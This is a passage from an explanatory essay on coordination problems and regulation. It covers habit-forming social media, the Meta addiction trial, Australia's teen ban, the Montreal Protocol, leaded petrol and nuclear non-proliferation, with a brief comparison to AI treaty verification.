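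3. The added minutes strengthen the habit too, so they lead to another 0.49 × 0.49 minutes, and so on. In the long run, each minute of temptation produces 1 + 0.49 + 0.24 + … minutes of use, or about 1.96.

Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of 153.

About half of the 31 per cent therefore comes from the model's treatment of habit. If the model were right, the effect of the limits would have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. On the other hand, the model assumes that the limits remove all temptation. If they removed only part of it, the true effect of temptation would be larger than estimated.

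All the participants were adults who had answered an advertisement, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so other people might respond less. Participants also varied widely around the average. According to *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

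Before the experiment, only 5 per cent of participants used an app to limit their phone use. One possible reason is that people slightly underestimate their future use. Participants without the new tools did so by about six minutes a day. Those who expected the bonus predicted, correctly, that cutting down would make later restraint easier, but they hardly cut down before the payments began.

The brief estimates that self-control problems cost Americans about $20 billion a year, while a single platform gives its users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. By these figures, people overuse a product that is still well worth having. But economists usually estimate such benefits by asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

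### The cost of leaving alone

The answer changes if everybody leaves together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered American college students two ways to give up TikTok for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024; published in the American Economic Review in 2025). They first asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account while others kept theirs. They then asked whether she would like every participating student at her university, including herself, to deactivate, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that.

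The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw a random offer, and a student selected for the study would receive that offer if it was higher than her price. Exaggerating her price would not raise the payment, but it could make her miss a deal she wanted.

TikTok users asked for an average of $55 to quit alone, but they were willing to pay $24 for everyone to quit. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and quitting alone, which is $55 worse, is worth −$79. The average user therefore stays on TikTok despite preferring that nobody used it.

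This is a *product market trap*, in which people use a product they wish did not exist, because abstaining while others use it is worse. Instagram's average was also negative, though much closer to zero.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Value of using it while others do | −$24 | −$6 |
| Implied value of being the only one off it | −$79 | −$53 |
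| Users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Students who did not use the platforms provide a rough check on the implied losses of $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram. They would pay an average of $65 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have others leave Instagram. Both amounts are somewhat lower than the implied losses, as one might expect from people who had chosen to stay away. The Instagram average comes from only 25 students.

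Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with map apps such as Google Maps and Waze to test whether the students just disliked big technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. Students valued map apps less when the choice covered everyone, so general dislike may explain some of the result for social media. But the value of map apps, which few people feel left out for not using, stayed large and positive.

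The size of the trap is much less certain than its existence. The median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at +$10, even though the average was negative. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and most of the final sample were women. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The campus-wide deactivation never took place, because it required two thirds of the students at a university to sign up and no university came close enough. Students in the Instagram study had estimated a 45 per cent chance that it would happen.

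The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When simply asked whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. TikTok had been the less popular of the two when money was at stake.

A trap like this would be fairly easy to escape if people only needed to know that their friends would leave too. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this by asking users how much they would have to be paid to quit if the researchers were also paying all the other participating students to quit. Compared with quitting alone, the average price fell from $55 to $39 for TikTok and from $47 to $37 for Instagram. About 70 per cent of users still wanted money, down from about 90 per cent.

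So a mass departure would persuade some of these students to leave, but most would still prefer to stay on the app. Their situation is closer to the twenty countries' prisoners' dilemma than to an assurance game, which suggests that voluntary pledges would often break down. The price might fall further if friends elsewhere left too, since students estimated that only 60 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram went to college with them.

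The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, mentioned by 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Temptation and social pressure probably reinforce each other, because when a student can't stop posting, her friends miss more if they leave the platform. Allcott and colleagues' model leaves out this interaction, so it may understate the total effect of self-control problems.

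### Why platforms compete for compulsive users

Most social media companies sell advertising, so they earn money from time that users later regret as well as from time they enjoy. Suppose a company removed everything that makes its app hard to put down, and its users then behaved like people without self-control problems. Allcott and colleagues estimate that they would spend 31 per cent less time on the app. If advertising revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose almost a third of it. Users might spend some of the time they no longer spent there on a rival app that still played videos automatically.

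A company can make an app addictive without intending to. Platforms constantly test different versions of a feature on users, and a company that keeps whichever version holds attention longest will gradually build an app that is hard to leave. Competitors then copy what works, as they did with feeds of short videos.

Companies can also profit from making life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's messaging app, which shows texts from other iPhones in blue and texts from Android phones in green, so everyone in a group can see who doesn't have an iPhone. Marking them out this way may help Apple sell iPhones even if it does nothing for the people who buy them.

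They suggest that competition authorities might need to reduce the size of networks, since a larger network is harder to stay out of. Allcott and colleagues' brief also notes that platforms with few rivals may have little reason to compete on users' well-being. But breaking up a big platform might not reduce scrolling, because the smaller companies would still compete for users' time, perhaps with even more aggressive feeds.

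### The evidence in K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury had to decide whether companies were responsible for such a design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She said compulsive use had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, fought the case, while TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

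Section 230, a US law, protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to the Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw.

KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that Kaley's lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young people to stay on its platforms, but weaker evidence about what made her ill. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had spent an average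 of one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

But her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media was the only or main cause. After deliberating for nine days, a majority of the jurors found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

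The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Google has also appealed, so a higher court could still decide that Section 230 covers these features.

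An award of $6 million is negligible for either company. But young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts, and the same award in each would total almost $20 billion. This probably helps explain why few companies have risked another verdict. According to *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026), the next two young plaintiffs in line for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the two after them settled with every defendant, reaching the last settlement during their trial. More test trials are due in March 2027.

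In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay nearly all US states up to $18 billion over ten years and to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026), Meta owes $5 billion of this only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar agreements. This condition makes sense if Meta expects to lose teenagers to any rival without such limits, and it gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other companies.

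### The dispute over mental health

A jury can conclude that an app harmed one young woman without settling whether such apps harm young people in general. Experiments that get people to use these apps less have found modest benefits. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the bonus raised participants' overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement came mainly from better concentration. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero.

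Their brief compares this with two experiments in which people deactivated their accounts. Four weeks without Facebook also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved it by about 0.05. The 0.09 effect is roughly 25 to 40 per cent of that of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy, so it isn't trivial for something free.

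The public argument is mostly about whether smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they are. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied in *Nature* that most of the research shows only correlations, and that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being among adolescents in large surveys.

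Each side's evidence has gaps. A tiny average correlation doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority. In deactivation experiments, people know they have quit, so some may report feeling better because they expect to. These experiments also last only weeks, and the participants have mostly been adults.

Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest another problem with experiments on individuals. Someone who leaves Instagram for an experiment also misses what her friends are doing there, so the study measures the benefit of scrolling less minus the harm of being left out. If her whole school left, she might benefit more. Such experiments could therefore find almost no effect even if social media were making a whole generation less happy, although this doesn't show that it is.

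School phone bans come closer to testing what happens when everyone stops using social media at once. By May 2026, at least 37 US states had restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues' brief cites studies in which such restrictions improved students' well-being, academic performance or both. But the bans apply only during school hours, and they also remove distractions other than social media.

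Overall, the evidence suggests that heavy use slightly lowers the average adult's well-being, but the evidence is too weak to show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### Australia's ban for under-16s

Australia acted before that dispute was settled. Since December 2025, it has required ten platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined for failing to comply, but children and parents can't.

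Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed more than 4,000 children and families. In the first three months of the under-16 social media ban, the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* also reports this drop of about a fifth. The share of children using any restricted platform fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

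Out of every hundred children, about ten gave up their accounts but only about four stopped using the platforms. The law restricts accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in or borrow an older brother's phone. This kind of use may be less compulsive than using her own account, with its followers and notifications. If so, the fall in total use understates what the ban achieved.

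Other studies also found that most children stayed on social media. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that 85 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using it six months after the ban began. But small studies can't easily detect a fall as small as the one eSafety found. A BMJ study of the ban included 408 adolescents, and even a random sample of that size can only measure a share near 85 per cent to within about 3.5 points either way.

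If Australian children are in the same kind of trap as the American students, a weakly enforced ban might make the most obedient children worse off. A girl who obeys the ban while four fifths of her classmates ignore it is left out, and she gets little of the benefit she would have had if everyone had left social media. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who first proposed restrictions, accepts that children will get around the law but thinks they will still use social media less than they would without a shared standard.

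Enforcement got tougher in 2026. In March, eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children had been able to repeat age checks until they passed, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*. Parliament then doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million and let the regulator demand documents and question employees. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* reports that in October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action over all five platforms.

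Meta had removed about 1.5 million accounts under Australia's social media ban by December, half of them since July, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Meta credits better AI detection, but the prospect of a lawsuit may have encouraged it to improve that detection. The total counts accounts rather than children, so a child who loses three accounts is counted three times.

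Australia's High Court may strike down the country's social media ban for children. In November it heard challenges to the ban (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). The challengers argue that the ban violates the constitution's protection of political communication, because teenagers get news and exchange opinions on social media.

### Pledges, bans and rules on design

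Some American parents have tried to solve the coordination problem without a law. Families who join Wait Until 8th promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined. The pledge probably works best for parents who would gladly wait if others did, and less well for the many children who, like the college students, would still want to be online after their friends had left.

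A ban can remove even children who would rather stay on social media, but it takes away the benefits for all children along with the harms. A teenager in a remote town may have no other way of meeting people who share her interests. Rules on design let her keep her account while removing features that make it hard to stop using it. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, for example, prohibits platforms from showing users under 18 an algorithmically selected feed unless their parents consent. Design rules can also protect adults, whom Australia's ban doesn't cover.

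In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It objected to the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised feed, and said its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok can contest the finding, but a final decision against it could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

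The criticism of TikTok's tools fits what Allcott and colleagues found. Participants in their experiment used limits that were mostly hard to override, whereas Apple's and Google's built-in tools let people dismiss a limit at once. A short delay might be a reasonable compromise. If someone has to wait two minutes for another half hour, the temptation may pass, but she can still answer an urgent message after the wait.

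Design rules also help companies that would lose users to their rivals if they alone turned off autoplay. A company risks much less if the law makes every platform turn it off. An inspector can check for autoplay by opening the app, which is far easier than checking the ages of millions of users. Personalised feeds are harder to police because a company can change what its algorithm favours without any visible change to the app.

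Regulators also have to tell addictive features from enjoyable ones, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would want the feature if they chose in advance. For example, if most people would turn off autoplay for the week ahead but watch for hours when it is on, it is probably exploiting a self-control problem. If they would leave it on, they probably just like it. Platforms could run this test on millions of users, but independent researchers usually can't, because the companies control the apps and the data.

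## Control through substitutes and trade rules

Governments also used rules that bound every competitor at once to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals and leaded petrol. Both efforts largely succeeded, but phasing out the chemicals took a few decades and phasing out leaded petrol took about a century.

### From a warning to a treaty

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are gases that manufacturers used in fridges, spray cans and foam. They don't burn, they are barely toxic and they react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

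1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

Nobody had measured any ozone loss when Molina and Rowland published their theory, although a later modelling paper, *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, dates the first effects to the decade before. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Then estimates of the eventual damage fell, public interest faded and world CFC production began to grow again.

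In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. No model had predicted such a hole. Its cause was still in dispute when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the warning about CFCs. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Research aircraft were flying into the hole the same month, and soon after the signing their measurements showed that chlorine was to blame.

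### What acting alone was worth

In the twenty-country example, each country waits for the others because a cut costs it more than it gets back. The United States, by contrast, stood to gain more from cutting CFCs than the cut would cost it. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) compares the American government's estimates for the Montreal Protocol with two economists' estimates for the Kyoto Protocol.

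| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, made alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts, made alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap between them is far too large for the different base years to matter. As Sunstein notes, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it. Each dollar spent would have returned about $65.

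Most of that benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades, so the estimate depends on how analysts value a life saved in, say, 2060. But even if they had overstated the benefits fifty-fold, acting alone would still have been worth the cost. Kyoto's benefits to the United States would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the costs. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan’s cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), Sunstein later argued that President Reagan ignored ridicule from fellow conservatives because preventing cancer was enough to justify the treaty.

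Britain, by contrast, was reluctant to limit CFCs but supported limits on greenhouse gases (Orszag and Dinan, 2011, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*). So we can't explain the two outcomes by saying that some countries simply favour environmental treaties.

The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison plays down real differences between the two problems, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. His objection is stronger for Kyoto, since the economists made their estimates before solar panels became cheap. It hardly affects the result for CFCs, because the estimated benefits were so much larger than the costs. But the American figures don't explain why India, with less money and few fridges, would have wanted to join.

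### Few producers and new substitutes

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a couple of dozen other firms made most of the rest. Governments could therefore control CFCs at the factory. If thousands of workshops had been making them, governments would probably have managed little more than a ban on CFC spray cans in rich countries.

When the treaty was signed in 1987, substitutes were ready for only some uses of CFCs, though people often say that ready substitutes are why it worked. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump. Chemists knew of candidates to replace the CFCs in fridges and car air conditioners, but nobody was selling a replacement on any scale. Electronics companies also used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and over the next few years they found that they could clean the boards with water-based products, or solder them in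 a way that left nothing to clean off.

The treaty itself brought many of these substitutes to market, because developers could be sure that customers would need them. Without substitutes, governments would probably have exempted refrigeration, since few voters would have given up their fridges to protect the ozone layer.

Historians disagree about whether DuPont led this change or followed it. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer. It looked for substitutes but cut back this work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits.

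Some scholars think DuPont saw a chance to make money, because it could sell substitutes at a higher price than CFCs and a treaty would force customers to buy them. Others think DuPont gave in to stronger evidence and to the threat of American rules that would not have applied to its foreign competitors. On 4 March 1988, DuPont told three senators that the science did not justify ending production. Eleven days later, a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

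These dates suggest that DuPont followed the push for a ban rather than leading it. A company counting on a ban would have had little reason to resist one six months after the treaty. However, DuPont may have wanted mild limits for commercial reasons and been surprised by how strict they became. Either way, it could afford to stop, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

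From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from countries outside it. By 1993 they had also stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. A country outside the treaty could escape these restrictions by keeping to its limits.

The earlier treaty model explains why such a threat is credible and why it becomes stronger as more countries join. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992. Without the trade limits, industrial countries would probably still have cut their own CFCs, since they benefited from doing so. But factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members.

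The members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain any, such as circuit boards. They dropped the idea because customs officers could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs.

Trade limits were less of a threat to China and India, which had huge markets at home. Both refused to sign a treaty that would make fridges more expensive in order to solve a problem rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching, such as replacing factory equipment. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes. Poorer countries also got ten more years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Without the money, the two countries would probably have stayed out for years while millions of their families bought a first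 fridge, and the new emissions would have cancelled much of what the members achieved.

Governments still argue over the fund every three years. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Almost half of this is left over from earlier years. The secretariat calls the sum adequate.

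### Limits that members could tighten

The cuts agreed in 1987 were much too small. At the time, people were releasing about 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, while sunlight in the stratosphere was destroying only about 100,000 tonnes. Halving emissions to 175,000 tonnes would have slowed the build-up in the air but not stopped it.

The negotiators had included a way to correct this. Members can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. The decision binds all of them, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

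If every change had needed ratification, as Kyoto's second round of targets did, stricter limits would probably have taken effect years later, and some countries would never have accepted them.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used the Kigali Amendment of 2016 to add HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many fridges and air conditioners. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. Under the amendment, countries are to cut their use of HFCs by at least 80 per cent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

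### How far the ozone layer has recovered

By the secretariat's count, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A UN-backed panel of scientists assesses its condition every four years. In 2022 the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

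The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend.

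A more serious concern is a loophole in the treaty that still lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for making other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negotiators allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the study puts the real figure at about 3.6 per cent. Feedstock use also grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If these emissions continue, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

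Some other harmful chemicals aren't covered. China's emissions of dichloromethane, a common solvent, nearly tripled between 2011 and 2019. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that if world emissions stay at their 2019 level, the Antarctic ozone layer will recover about five years later than it would without these emissions.

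### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In 2018 scientists at NOAA found that somebody was breaking the treaty. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the last permitted uses should have ended in 2010, but EcoWatch reports that emissions in 2014–2016 were 25 per cent above their 2002–2012 average.

Old foam and fridges still leak CFC-11, so the scientists first had to rule out these leaks as the cause of the rise in emissions after 2012. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* found that leaks could not account for the rise, but that new production could. The gas was also building up in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and at an observatory in Hawaii it rose together with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

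Researchers located the source more precisely using measuring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels jumped when the wind came from eastern China. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) describes how they then used weather models to work out which emissions would have produced those readings. The main source was eastern China, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Meanwhile, EIA investigators had talked to Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11.

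Other governments demanded action, and China announced more inspections and stricter enforcement. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the drop (Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*). The drop was about as large as the earlier rise. EIA (2021) had warned that continued emissions on this scale could delay the ozone layer's recovery by a decade.

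Stephen Montzka, who led the NOAA team, called the episode a major test that the treaty appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, his research institute in Colorado. But the treaty's own reporting system had not revealed the illegal production. Scientists discovered it by measuring the air, and they could locate it because two stations happened to be downwind. Eastern China accounted for only part of the extra emissions, according to the University of Bristol, and nobody has fully identified the source of the rest.

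Members promised to extend the monitoring network after this episode. In November 2026 they discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but again failed to agree on how to run them. They also reached no agreement on illegal trade. A similar gap exists between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. So far, members have only encouraged one another to share data on it voluntarily.

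### Why leaded petrol took a century

Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, discovered in 1921 that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. (He later led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants.) Lead was already known to be poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations.

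The companies suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. After testing garage workers and drivers for a few months, the committee found no good reason for a ban but recommended that the government keep studying the question. The government left most of that work to the industry. For the next forty years, Robert Kehoe, whose mistaken exposure limit was described earlier, was the leading authority. His laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold leaded petrol.

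Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. He had found it even in people who lived far from traffic, though some of them ate from lead-glazed dishes. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. In the late 1970s other researchers linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores.

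By then the United States was already phasing out leaded petrol, largely because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had prompted carmakers to fit these to reduce smog, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from the mid-1970s. The government also limited lead to protect health, and in 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90 per cent after estimating that the benefits would be several times the costs. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990.

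Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol for cars by 2000. But more than a hundred countries still sold it in 2002, when UNEP and its partners began a campaign to help them switch. Algeria was the last to stop selling it, in July 2021.

Most of the lead from a car's exhaust lands near the road, so a country that bans leaded fuel gets most of the benefit. Free-riding between countries therefore can't explain why the bans took so long. Part of the explanation is that the people who sold lead paid for the research on it. The damage was also hard to see, because a child who has lost a few IQ points looks like any other child.

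The substitutes were cheap for society, but not always for the companies that had to switch. Engineers knew in the 1920s that ethanol also prevents knocking, but a car needs far more ethanol than lead for the same effect, and nobody could patent ethanol. Refineries could make better petrol without either additive, but they had to buy new equipment, which was a serious obstacle for a poor country with one old refinery.

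Because the harm was local, other countries also had less reason to help or put pressure on countries that were slow to phase out leaded petrol. No treaty restricted their trade, and no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund paid for new refineries. The remaining producers of the lead additive looked for customers wherever the additive was legal. Innospec, the last big producer, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

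### What the two cases share, and what was luck

Customers gave up very little in either case. Fridges kept working without CFCs, and cars ran on unleaded petrol. Governments had a limited number of chemical plants and refineries to inspect, and their rules applied to all competitors in a country at once. Poorer countries finished last in both phase-outs, and many needed outside help.

Some of the success was luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so a hole might have opened all over the world by the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause. Instead, the hole appeared over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives and scientists were already measuring ozone. It was also lucky that CFCs were a small part of DuPont's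 business, and that lead damaged the catalytic converters designed to reduce smog. But negotiators deliberately created the trade limits, the fund and the power to tighten limits.

People who call the Montreal Protocol a model for AI correctly note that only a few companies build the most capable systems, and an AI treaty could copy the protocol's adjustable limits. But OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for nearly all their income, and no harmless substitute does everything a highly capable general model can do. A secret training run also releases no gas that monitoring stations abroad could detect, so a treaty would need another way to detect violations.

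## Control through verification and shared limits on weapons and research

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted" by the feeling that, unless test ban talks succeeded, ten countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, up from four at the time, and 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

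We can't credit treaties with the whole difference between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and had reason to describe a frightening alternative, and some countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. But many governments were at least tempted. By most counts, about thirty countries have explored, started or completed a weapons programme.

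### What keeps the number of nuclear states low

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology.

Many governments saw little reason to have a nuclear bomb unless a neighbour might get one. Argentina and Brazil, for example, both worked on nuclear technology that could have led to weapons, then in 1991 set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Their situation was closer to an assurance game than to the twenty countries' prisoners' dilemma, because each was content without a bomb as long as the other had none.

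Inspections provide that assurance. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iraq evaded these checks in the 1980s by working at undeclared sites, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many members have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

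Controls on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, make inspection manageable. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are the useful kind, uranium-235. To make reactor fuel, an enrichment plant removes about 800 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 200, or 3.5 per cent. Removing another 192 leaves 7 in 8, close to the 90 per cent that bomb designers prefer. A country that can make reactor fuel has therefore done most of the work of making a bomb's core. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters agreed on common rules for selling nuclear equipment.

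Security guarantees reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, so they had less need for their own. It could also withdraw its protection, and in the 1970s it used its influence to make South Korea and Taiwan stop work on nuclear weapons. But a weak guarantee can discredit later ones. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

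### States that armed anyway, and wars that nearly started

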